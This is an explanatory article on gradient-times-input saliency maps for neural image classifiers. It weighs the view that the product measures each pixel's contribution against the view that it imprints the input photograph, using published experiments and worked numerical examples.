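# Gradient times input saliency maps: whether the multiplication reveals the model's reasoning or copies the input image

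## Gradient maps, multiplication by the input, and the doubt it raised

A saliency map shows how important each pixel of an image is to a neural network's decision about that image. Engineers use these maps to check, for instance, whether a classifier that labels a photograph "gazelle" is responding to the animal or to the grass behind it. Gradient times input, one of the simplest ways to make a saliency map, multiplies the derivative of the network's score with respect to each pixel by that pixel's value. The maps usually look cleaner than maps of the derivative alone, with outlines that are easy to recognise. Critics suspect that the outlines come from the photograph, since its pixel values are part of the product. Defenders answer that the product measures a pixel's contribution to the score, which the derivative alone does not.

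### From an image to a gradient map

An image classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Saliency methods for classifiers normally explain the logit. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fell, so Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

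Their paper introduced the gradient saliency map for deep image classifiers and motivated it with a linear model. If the logit S is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any one image it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives ∂S/∂x_i, where x_i is the i-th input value. Arranged as an image, these derivatives form the gradient map. A large entry means that a small change to that pixel changes S a lot. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, produces the whole map in one backward pass.

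Gradient maps contain information about where objects are, even without multiplication by the image. Simonyan and colleagues used them to place bounding boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with a network trained on class labels but not object positions. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which did train on positions. A colour segmentation algorithm helped by spreading each map's bright spots over neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so the result somewhat overstates how well the raw maps locate objects.

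A raw gradient map, though, looks mostly like random speckle. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered several possible reasons. Scattered pixels may really decide the classification, in which case the map is accurate. Or an important feature may have "saturated" the score, so that small changes in the feature no longer affect it. They favoured the explanation that the derivative fluctuates sharply with tiny changes in the input. They moved gradually from one photograph to a copy with imperceptible noise added, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The classifier gave the right answer throughout, yet the derivatives for red, green and blue changed significantly.

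Later work suggests that the grain in gradient maps comes partly from how the network is built. Most image classifiers of this period are ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged, which puts a kink in the function at every unit. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-based Explanations*, trained otherwise identical networks with the kink smoothed to different degrees. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, three standard image collections, the gradient map became grainier as the units came closer to a true ReLU. Differentiation also adds some grain. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies, the rapid pixel-to-pixel variation that a viewer sees as noise.

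If much of the grain in a gradient map reflects the function the network computes, a cleaner map is not necessarily more accurate.

### The product and its three colours

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proposed to score each input value by

x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

A pixel with a value of 0.5 and a derivative of 4 scores 2, while a pixel with a value of 0 scores 0 whatever its derivative. The derivative depends on both the network and the image, but the pixel value does not depend on the network.

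Zero is therefore the method's baseline, the reference input that stands for the absence of a feature. The colour it corresponds to depends on how the image was prepared. Many networks receive pixel values with an average subtracted, so zero is a mid-tone, and both very dark and very bright pixels have large input factors. If black is coded as zero, only bright pixels have large factors. Shrikumar and colleagues used an input of all zeros after preprocessing as their reference.

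A colour image has three numbers at each pixel, for red, green and blue, so the formula gives three scores where the viewer wants one. Shrikumar and colleagues added the three scores. For gradient maps, Simonyan and colleagues had kept the largest absolute value, while *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) adds the three absolute values. These rules can give very different results. A pixel with scores of +3, −2 and −1 gets 0 under plain addition and vanishes from the map, but it gets 3 under Simonyan's rule and 6 when the absolute values are added.

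### What the viewer is shown

The scores can be displayed as a signed map or an absolute-value map. A signed map distinguishes positive scores from negative ones, usually with red for pixels that raise the logit and blue for pixels that lower it. An absolute-value map shows only the size of each score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left the absolute gradient map out of their comparisons because it doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

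Smilkov and colleagues found that whether to keep the signs of the derivatives or take their absolute values depends on the images. In MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black, a positive derivative reliably indicates support for the class. In ordinary photographs, the sign depends on the surroundings. A dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives, while a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. On ImageNet photographs, they got clearer maps from absolute values.

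Within one colour channel, an absolute-value map of gradient times input is an absolute gradient map with each entry multiplied by the absolute value of its pixel. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) recommended the product over the gradient alone because the product uses the input's sign and strength. Taking the absolute value discards the input's sign but keeps its strength.

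Another option is to show only the positive scores. Where positive and negative scores are about equally common, this blanks roughly half the pixels, so the map looks sparser for a reason unrelated to multiplication. Captum's *TorchVision Interpret* tutorial displays only the positive scores of a related method, integrated gradients.

A few pixels have derivatives far above the rest, and if the brightest colour goes to the largest of them, nearly everything else turns black. Smilkov and colleagues capped the scores at the 99th percentile. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, that gives the top 500 or so the same maximum brightness and spreads the remaining range over the other 50,000. By default, Captum, a software library from Meta, sums the colour channels, takes absolute values, and caps the largest scores that together make up 2% of the total, which may be far fewer than 2% of the pixels. Two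 tools can therefore display the same scores with visibly different contrast.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, from 2026, uses a form of gradient times input that passes through selected hidden units. To make its contribution maps, the researchers kept only positive scores, averaged the colours, filtered out noise, multiplied the contrast by seven and clipped the result, then used it as a mask over the input image. The input image therefore enters the final picture twice, as a factor in the scores and as the image under the mask. Masking a photograph is a reasonable way to point at a region, but sharp edges in the masked photograph are not evidence about the underlying scores.

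### The figure of 2016

*Not Just A Black Box* introduced the product almost in passing, in a paper mainly about a new method, DeepLIFT. It stated that saliency maps "can be substantially improved by simply multiplying the gradient with the input signal". It gave a mathematical reason, that the product approximates how the output would change if the input were set to zero, and cited a figure as evidence of the improvement.

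The network in that figure was a VGG16, a widely used deep convolutional design. It was trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes. The figure shows each original image beside three maps: the absolute value of the gradient, the positive part of gradient times input, and the positive part of the DeepLIFT scores.

The product map multiplied the gradient by the input, but it also treated sign differently. The gradient map showed the size of every score, positive or negative, while the product map had its negative scores removed, as the caption states. A reader who finds the product map cleaner cannot tell from the figure how much each change contributed. Separating the two effects would require comparing the absolute values of the product and the gradient, or the positive parts of both. The comparison was also purely visual, and Shrikumar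 and colleagues reported no measurement on these images of whether the cleaner map was closer to what the network had computed.

They did not regard the product as good enough either. In a second experiment, they trained a network to detect two short DNA patterns that had to occur together in a sequence. Gradient times input missed one of the patterns, while DeepLIFT found both. This result has little bearing on the dispute about images, because the DNA letters were coded as ones and zeros. At each position the product is just the gradient for the letter present, so multiplying by the input cannot copy a picture into the map.

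Ancona and colleagues wrote that the proposal was at first meant to make attribution maps sharper, as did Fel (2024) in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models. The 2016 text mentions improvement but not sharpness. Still, it is fair to read the proposal as cosmetic, because its evidence on photographs was a set of pictures for readers to inspect.

### Three relatives

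Much of the evidence on gradient times input comes from experiments on methods that resemble it.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, often a black image, to the input image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

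Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. It divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it distributes the differences between each unit's activation on the image and its activation on a reference input.

These methods match gradient times input to varying degrees. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network the standard form of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input, so findings about one apply to the other. DeepLIFT also gives these scores if the baseline is zero and the network has no additive constants (biases).

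Integrated gradients can give a very different score from gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues used a one-input function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero, although only x could have raised the output. Integrated gradients averages the slope from 0 to 2, which is one half, and multiplies it by 2, giving x the full score of 1.

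With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input. If this multiplication is shown to shape the maps from integrated gradients, there is reason to expect the same of gradient times input. The size of the effect may differ, because the two methods multiply the input by different quantities.

### A method still on offer

Gradient times input is still standard in software for explaining neural networks. Captum's code for it is essentially one multiplication, with a reference to the 2016 paper. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* justify the method by the linear model, where a coefficient times its input is that input's contribution to the total. Xplique's *Gradient ⊙ Input* page gives the same formula and recommends applying it to the layer before the softmax. In Interpreto, a library for language models, multiplication by the input is an option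 in the integrated gradients tool and is on by default.

A gradient times input map of a photograph is likely to contain recognisable parts of the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues were the first to doubt in print that this structure comes from the network. They suspected imprinting, which is the appearance of image structure in a map because of the input factor and not because of what the model learned. Some imprinting is hard to avoid when one factor of every score is the pixel value, so the dispute is about the amount. The question is how much of the visible structure would remain if the photograph, formula and display settings stayed the same but the model had learned nothing.

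## The view that the product measures each pixel's contribution

Defenders of gradient times input agree that the photograph shapes the map and think it should, because the network computed its score from the pixel values. A pixel's contribution to the score depends on both its value and how the network responds to it.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The argument starts from the kind of linear model that also motivated the gradient map:

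y = Σ w_i x_i

The gradient map of this model shows the weights w_i. Each weight measures how much the score would change if its pixel changed slightly, but explaining the current score requires w_i x_i, the amount that pixel i adds to the sum. A pixel with a large weight and a value close to zero adds almost nothing to this score, even though the model is sensitive to it.

Ancona and colleagues illustrated the difference with two investments. A person's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The next dollar would add more to that capital if put into the second investment, because the derivatives are 1.05 and 10. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000, which reverses the ranking given by the derivatives.

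They called the derivative a local attribution because it describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the actual input. They called the product a global attribution because it describes the effect of a feature's presence compared with a baseline. Local attributions suit someone who wants to alter the output, such as by finding small changes to an image that fool a classifier. They argued that people who want an explanation usually want a global attribution. They conceded that multiplication often sharpens the maps and that nobody knew how much of the sharpness came from the image, but their argument for the product did not depend on how the maps look.

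### Estimating the effect of setting a pixel to zero

A deep network is not linear, so the product can only approximate a pixel's contribution. Near the image x, a first-order Taylor expansion treats the logit f as a straight line in each pixel. Setting pixel i to zero changes it by −x_i, and the expansion predicts that the logit will fall by

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

which is the gradient times input score. This was the mathematical reason that Shrikumar and colleagues gave for the product in 2016. The estimate takes the slope at the actual image and assumes that it stays the same all the way down to zero.

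One can also measure the fall directly by setting the pixel to zero and running the network again, a method Ancona and colleagues called Occlusion-1. It needs an extra run for every pixel, about 50,000 for an image of 224 by 224, while the product needs one forward and one backward pass. They also showed that the measured fall equals x_i times the average derivative as the pixel goes from zero to its actual value. The pixel value is therefore a factor in Occlusion-1 scores even though the method doesn't deliberately multiply by the image, which is a good reply to the suspicion that the input factor is an artificial addition.

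The Taylor estimate goes wrong when the slope changes on the way to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues gave the example of a small network with two inputs, both at −1, and an output of 0.1. A ReLU unit is off at this point, so both derivatives and both products are zero, yet setting the inputs to zero would raise the output to 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the smooth function 1 − e^(−5x). Its value at x = 1 is about 0.993 higher than at zero, but the product gives x a score of only 0.034. In both examples the error comes from the derivative, so a gradient map would miss the same inputs.

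### Scores that add up to the logit

For one class of networks the scores add up exactly. Take a ReLU network without biases and multiply every pixel by the same positive number λ. Every weighted sum in the first layer is then λ times as large. A ReLU returns either zero or its input, so its output is also λ times as large. The same holds in each later layer, and the logit therefore satisfies

f(λx) = λf(x)

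Now differentiate both sides with respect to λ. The right side gives f(x). The left side gives the sum of x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at λx. At λ = 1 this becomes

Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = f(x)

The left side is the sum of the gradient times input scores, so the method satisfies completeness for these networks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) both derive the result from this scaling property.

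Consider a network with a single unit, ReLU(2x_1 − x_2), and the input (3, 1). The weighted sum is 5, so the unit is active and the derivatives are 2 and −1. The scores are 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × (−1) = −1, which add up to the output of 5.

If the unit has a bias of −2, its output drops to 3. The unit is still on and its derivatives don't change, so the scores remain 6 and −1, which add up to 5. The difference is the bias, which belongs to no pixel. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 3.6 and −0.6, which do add up to 3. Both scores shrink by 40% because the unit is off, and its derivatives are zero, for the first 40% of the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1).

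Srinivas and Fleuret restored the exact total by giving the biases scores of their own. For a ReLU network with biases b_j,

f(x) = Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j · ∂f/∂b_j

In the example, the derivative with respect to the bias is 1, so the bias scores −2 and the total is 3. In a convolutional network, each bias acts at every position of a layer, so its terms form a grid that one can display as an image. Their FullGrad method adds these grids to the gradient times input map. Before adding them, it takes absolute values and rescales each grid to run from 0 to 1. They acknowledged that the final map therefore no longer adds up to the logit.

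Scores can also add up to the correct total without being informative. Srinivas and Fleuret wrote the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2, where gradient times input gave a score of zero, the full gradient assigns the whole output to the first constant, so x gets no credit for having raised the output.

### How large the missing bias terms are

Gupta and Arora found that in VGG-19, a network with biases, the summed scores still rose roughly linearly with the logit. They had no theory for this, and their plot covers only one randomly selected image, which is thin evidence. A plausible reason for the result is that VGG networks rely little on biases. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. VGG-16 and VGG-19 lost less than 1% of accuracy,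 and the VGG-16 maps hardly changed (correlations above 0.95).

Most of the other networks stopped working, and all the ones that failed used batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each unit's activity using statistics collected during training. The shift acts as a bias, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that such implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. The straight line from VGG-19 is therefore a poor guide to most later classifiers.

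ResNet-50, which uses batch normalization, produced a logit of 18.3 for a photograph of a gazelle. Grabska-Barwińska multiplied activity by gradient at the pixels and at each of 17 layers above them, then summed the scores at each level. The sums differed greatly from 18.3, and many were negative. Grabska-Barwińska then shrank the biases to zero while retraining the network, which kept more than 99% of its performance. In the retrained network, every sum was 20.2, exactly its logit for the gazelle.

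Completeness also means that a large logit requires the gradient to align somewhat with the photograph, because the summed scores are the inner product of the two. Gupta and Arora put this inner product at 0.1 to 0.2 for the chosen class when both vectors have a length of about one. Two unrelated random vectors with 10,000 entries would give about 0.01, so the gradient of a trained network is more than noise. The alignment is still weak, which suggests that the positive and negative scores largely cancel.

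### Agreement with other methods

Defenders can also point to the product's agreement with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, which have a different rationale. The standard form of LRP is called ε-LRP, after a small number ε that prevents division by zero. Ancona and colleagues showed that ε-LRP is equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a unit's output to its input replaces the unit's derivative. For a ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off.

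ε-LRP and gradient times input differ for units other than ReLUs. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so the ratio of its output to its input becomes enormous near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then concentrated its scores on a few pixels.

DeepLIFT uses the ratio of the change in a unit's output to the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. If the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and each unit outputs zero for an input of zero, then every unit outputs zero at the baseline and the ratio is the same as in ε-LRP.

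In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives the same scores as gradient times input. Since f(λx) = λf(x), the derivatives are the same at every point on the line from zero to the image, so averaging them changes nothing. Evidence about integrated gradients in such a network would apply equally to gradient times input. Most published experiments used networks with biases, where the two can differ.

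This agreement supports the defence less than it may seem to, because all four methods use zero as the baseline and, in these networks, treat each unit in the same way. Any fault that comes from either choice would affect all four.

Sarpong and Commey classify gradient times input with the gradient and backpropagation methods, separately from path methods such as integrated gradients. They describe it as integrated gradients with a single step and a baseline of zero. According to them, a pixel that the function does not depend on always scores zero, and two networks that compute the same function always get the same map.

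They are inconsistent about completeness. In one table, they list the product as complete only for linear functions, while in another they list its completeness as conditional. The conditional entry is right, because a ReLU network without biases is not linear and the scores still add up to its output. They also say the product agrees with ε-LRP only in networks without biases, but Ancona and colleagues' proof allows biases as long as ε-LRP counts them in each unit's total.

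### Predicting the effect of removing several pixels

If the scores are contributions, the scores of any group of pixels should add up to the drop in the logit when that group is set to zero. Ancona and colleagues called this property sensitivity-n, where n is the number of pixels in the group. When the group includes every pixel, the property is called completeness.

For ReLU(2x_1 − x_2) at (3, 1), gradient times input satisfies sensitivity-n when n = 2 but not when n = 1. The scores are 6 for x_1 and −1 for x_2. Removing both inputs lowers the output by 5, the sum of the scores. Removing x_2 alone raises it by 1, which matches its score, but removing x_1 alone lowers it by 5 rather than 6 because the output cannot go below zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number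 per pixel cannot record how pixels interact.

They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each image and each n, they drew 100 random groups of n pixels and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the actual fall. They averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset and varied n from 1 to about 80% of the input features. The networks included simple ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10, Inception V3 for ImageNet photographs, and two that classified film reviews.

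Gradient times input did best on the simple networks. On a fully connected MNIST network with tanh units and 98.1% accuracy, it came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient-based methods did. A shallow review classifier with 87.3% accuracy behaved almost linearly, and all the methods gave the same scores on it, with the correlation at its maximum for nearly every n. On Inception V3, which classified 95.9% of the test photographs correctly, every gradient-based method was poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the network's logit. This result matters more than the one on MNIST because the dispute is mainly about photographs.

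Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned the same idea into an error score. Their "infidelity" is the average squared difference between the predicted change and the actual change. For maps that are multiplied by the image, they removed square patches, because removing one pixel from a photograph removes little information. Lower scores are better, and scores can be compared only within a column.

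| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not reported |
| Map optimised for this test | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

KernelSHAP estimates a pixel's average effect over many combinations of present and absent pixels. Yeh and colleagues computed the map in the last row to minimise this error, which gives it an unfair advantage over the others. It still shows how much lower the error can be with one score per pixel. The error of gradient times input was five to seven times as large.

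Integrated gradients did better than the product on MNIST but about the same on the two sets of colour photographs. KernelSHAP had about a third of the product's error on CIFAR-10, so the product is a crude estimate of the quantity that its defenders want it to measure.

### What a correct total leaves open

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how they are distributed among the pixels. For the output of 5 in the example, the scores (6, −1), (5, 0) and (2.5, 2.5) are all complete. A method that divided the logit equally among all the pixels of a photograph would also be complete, but its map would be uniform. The proof also holds for any weights, including random ones, so completeness cannot show that a map reflects something the network has learned.

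Only the signed scores have this property. In the example, a map of absolute values would show 6 and 1, which add up to 7, and a map of the positive scores alone would show 6. Positive and negative scores appear to cancel heavily in real networks, so the brightness of either map may have little to do with the size of the logit. The argument that the product exactly accounts for the score therefore applies to the signed map, whereas the 2016 figure showed only the positive part.

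Grabska-Barwińska tested whether completeness makes a map more useful. The test removed pixels from the least important upwards until the network changed its decision, and compared the result with removal guided by maps of other images. A good map lets one remove more of the picture before the decision changes. In ResNet-50, removing the biases made the gradient times input map complete but did not improve it at the pixel level. Signed maps from most of the deeper layers did improve. Grabska-Barwińska concluded that completeness "is not essential for interpretability".

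In VGG-16, where biases matter little, gradient times input did worse on this test than the plain gradient. This is evidence against the view that the product measures each pixel's contribution, but the two maps were computed differently. The product map added the three colour channels before taking the absolute value, so opposite signs could cancel, while the gradient map added them afterwards. Yeh and colleagues also argued that local and global maps capture different things and should be compared separately.

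Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, in general, no single saliency map can both describe the network's local function alone and provide enough information to recover the logit. Around any given image, a ReLU network is a linear function with one weight per pixel and one constant. A map of the function alone should stay the same as long as the network applies that linear function. But the map has only one number per pixel, so it can't record both the weights and the constant, and in general the logit can't be recovered from it.

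They illustrate the resulting oddities in integrated gradients with a function that equals x_1 + 3x_2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x_1 + x_2 when both are larger. Integrated gradients gives scores of 10 and 6 at (4, 4) but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), although the same formula applies at both points. Gradient times input gives 12 and 4 at the first point and 4.5 and 1.5 at the second, so x_1 keeps three times the score of x_2. Its ranking can still change with the input values. At (1.1, 4) it gives x_1 a score of 3.3 and x_2 a score of 4, even though the function is three times as sensitive to x_1. A defender would call this correct, because x_2 added more to the output.

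The same reasoning makes some image structure in the map legitimate. Grabska-Barwińska trained a linear classifier without biases on MNIST, so the gradient map for each class is the same for every image. When the input is a handwritten 3, the product map for the class "3" marks nearly all the digit's pixels as positive. When the input is a 6, the product map for the class "1" marks most of the digit's pixels as negative. The shape in these maps comes from the image and the signs come from the weights, but each score is still the amount its pixel added to the logit. A recognisable outline therefore doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. It also doesn't show that the model has learned the outline, since almost any other set of weights would have produced it too.

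This view assumes that zero is a sensible stand-in for a missing feature, so that a pixel at zero deserves no score. Ancona and colleagues defended zero because an all-zero input usually leaves every logit near zero, and they called the choice reasonable but arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey consider it "almost always wrong for image inputs", because a black pixel can itself be a feature. In Ancona and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the background had the value −1 and the strokes +1. Zero was therefore mid-grey, and even the empty background could receive a score because it differed from the baseline.

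## The view that the product copies the image

Critics of gradient times input accept its arithmetic but object to how people interpret the map. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird tends to conclude that the network used that outline, but multiplying almost any gradient by the photograph can make the outline appear.

### An edge that the gradient does not have

Smilkov and colleagues wrote in 2017 that multiplying the gradient by the input gives simpler and sharper pictures, but that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. They did not determine how much of the sharpness comes from this effect. They also accepted the linear-model argument for the product, so they printed their maps both with and without the multiplication.

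The effect appears even in a strip of six pixels. Suppose a model's logit is half the sum of the pixel values, so every derivative is 0.5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The gradient map is flat, while the product map has a step in the middle. The model can't detect edges, since its logit is still 1.5 when the pixels are shuffled. If the shuffled strip alternates between dark and bright, the product map shows stripes, which the model can't detect either.

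As a defender would point out, each bright pixel did add 0.4 to the logit, four times as much as a dark one, and the scores do add up to 1.5. But a viewer would be wrong to take the step between the bright and dark scores as a sign that the model responded to the boundary.

The result of the multiplication also depends on how the image is coded. Subtracting a constant from every pixel changes which shade counts as zero, and adding a constant to the logit can compensate for this. The model then gives each picture the same output as before, and its gradient is still 0.5 everywhere, but the product changes.

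| Shade coded as zero | Scores on the left | Scores on the right | Absolute-value map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.1 | 0.4 | Right half brighter |
| White | −0.4 | −0.1 | Left half brighter |
| Mid-grey | −0.15 | 0.15 | Flat |

When mid-grey is zero, the edge disappears from the absolute-value map but remains in the signed map. The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows.

Multiplying by the input can also hide important pixels. Smilkov and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as zero, the ball's pixels are always zero in the product map, however much the classifier relies on them.

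### One photograph and two random vectors

A perfectly flat gradient is unusual. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead replaced the gradient with random noise, without using a network. They took an ImageNet photograph x and drew two unrelated random vectors, u and v, with one entry for each input value. They multiplied the photograph by each vector, entry by entry, and compared the results. They tried vectors from both uniform and truncated normal distributions.

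Adebayo and colleagues found that multiplying the same photograph by drastically different random vectors gave products that looked alike, because the photograph dominated them. The likeness can't have come from the vectors, since the photograph was the only thing the products had in common. In a separate calibration, they compared pairs of independent Gaussian noise masks on four similarity measures, and every average score was within 0.002 of zero.

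"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" suggests that methods which approximate the product "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradient looks noisy, as gradient maps of photographs usually do. These methods include integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP.

A linear model with random weights is a case where the experiment describes a real model exactly. Its gradient map is the list of weights, which looks like white noise. Its gradient times input map is the photograph multiplied by that noise, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same map. (The formula in the paper has a stray factor of one half, which makes no difference to the picture.)

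Each score is still the amount its pixel adds to the logit. But two such models share only a stronger response to larger inputs, which comes from multiplying and adding rather than from anything they learned.

### Why the two products look alike

We can calculate how closely the product resembles the input image. The derivation in this part is ours, not Adebayo and colleagues'.

Let the entries of u and v be independent standard normal numbers, and consider only pixels that are not zero. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum:

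log|x_i u_i| = log|x_i| + log|u_i|

log|x_i v_i| = log|x_i| + log|v_i|

The first term on the right is the same in both lines, and V is its variance across the pixels of the photograph. The random terms are independent of each other and of the photograph, so the covariance of the two sums is V.

Each sum has a variance of V plus the variance of log|u_i|. For a standard normal number, the second part is π²/8, or about 1.23. (The logarithm of u_i² has variance π²/2, and log|u_i| is half of that logarithm, which divides the variance by four.) The correlation between the two maps, measured on the logarithms of their absolute values, is therefore

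V / (V + π²/8)

The covariance of the signed products is the average of x_i² u_i v_i, which has an expected value of zero because the signs of u_i and v_i are unrelated. For any photograph with many pixels, the signed correlation will therefore be close to zero. Whether the same two maps are correlated can thus depend on whether the signs are kept.

V measures the spread of the pixel values on a logarithmic scale. *Statistics of Natural Images and Models* (Huang and Mumford, 1999) measured this spread in about 4,000 outdoor and other everyday photographs from a calibrated camera. The logarithm of light intensity had a standard deviation of 0.79 around each image's average, so V ≈ 0.79² ≈ 0.62.

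Classifiers rarely receive raw light intensity, though. Ordinary image files store roughly the intensity raised to the power 1/2.2, which divides V by almost five. Rescaling the pixels to run from −1 to 1 raises V, because it places many pixels near zero, where the logarithm changes quickly. If the values were spread evenly over that range, V would be exactly 1.

| Pixel values | V | Correlation of absolute maps (logarithms) | Correlation of signed maps |
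|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image file, black as zero | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Light intensity, black as zero | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0 |

The formula also covers colour images whose red, green and blue scores are added at each pixel. The sum is again normally distributed, and its typical size is the square root of the sum of the three squared pixel values. This value replaces |x_i| in the formula.

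Two maps can look alike even when their correlation is only 0.09 or 0.34, partly because each resembles the photograph more than it resembles the other map. Each map's correlation with the photograph, again on logarithms, is the square root of the figure in the table, or 0.58 for light intensity.

The larger reason is that people see regions of an image rather than single pixels. In a patch of 10 by 10 pixels that all have the same value, the average of |u_i| is about 0.80, and it varies from patch to patch by only about 8%. A patch with pixel values twice as large as its neighbour's will therefore look about twice as bright in the absolute-value map, with either random vector. Because the noise largely averages out over a region, a shape covering many pixels stays visible even where the pixel-by-pixel correlation is low.

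In a signed map, a patch of mixed red and blue speckles averages close to zero because the two colors cancel. The speckles are still more intense where the pixel values are larger, so an outline can show up in the map's texture even though the signed correlation between two such maps is zero.

Pixels that are exactly zero, which the formula leaves out, strengthen the resemblance. They are zero in both products, so two maps of an image with a large black background agree perfectly over most of their area. Adebayo and colleagues noted that the input dominates especially in such sparse images. For handwritten digits, this alone sets a minimum for some of the similarity scores that researchers use.

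### Edges in the gradient itself

A photograph can also get into a map without the input factor. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that several methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients but not gradient times input, gave similar maps for trained and random networks. Their initial conjecture was that the maps mostly reflect the lower layers, where the architecture has a strong influence whatever the weights are. As support, they cited work in which a convolutional network with random weights produced features good enough for 2% test error on MNIST.

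*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* works this idea out for a very small network. A single 3-by-3 filter with random weights passes over a greyscale image, a ReLU unit at each position keeps the positive results, and the logit is the sum of all the units. Away from the border, the derivative for pixel (i, j) is

Σ a_(i+k, j+l) · w_(k, l), with k and l each running from −1 to 1

Here w holds the nine filter weights, and a is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off. The pixel's own value doesn't appear in the formula. The photograph affects the result only by determining which of the nine nearby units are on.

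In a uniform region, the nine units all receive the same input, so they are all on or all off, and neighbouring pixels get the same derivative. Near an edge, some units switch, so the sum includes a different set of weights and the derivative changes. The gradient map therefore shows the edge, even though nobody has trained the filter to detect edges.

The six-pixel strip can be used again, now with a filter that multiplies the left neighbour by 1, the pixel itself by −2 and the right neighbour by 0.5. These weights add up to −0.5, so a unit in a uniform part of the strip gets a negative input and is off. The unit centred on the third pixel receives

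0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

and is on. The unit centred on the fourth receives 0.2 − 1.6 + 0.4 = −1.0 and is off. Only one unit is on, so the derivatives for the six pixels are 0, 1, −2, 0.5, 0 and 0. The gradient map marks the boundary and is blank elsewhere, without any multiplication by the image.

Unlike the map in the first example, which copied brightness and so was brighter across the whole right half, this map highlights only the boundary. The two uniform parts look identical in it, although one is four times as bright as the other in the image. (If the pixel values had been centred on zero, the two parts would have had opposite signs, and their units could have been in different states.) The network's output also depends on the boundary, since the one active unit supplies the entire logit of 0.2.

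This effect isn't strictly imprinting, because it involves no multiplication by the input, but the model didn't learn the edge either. Removing the multiplication to get rid of copied structure may still leave outlines that any filter would have produced.

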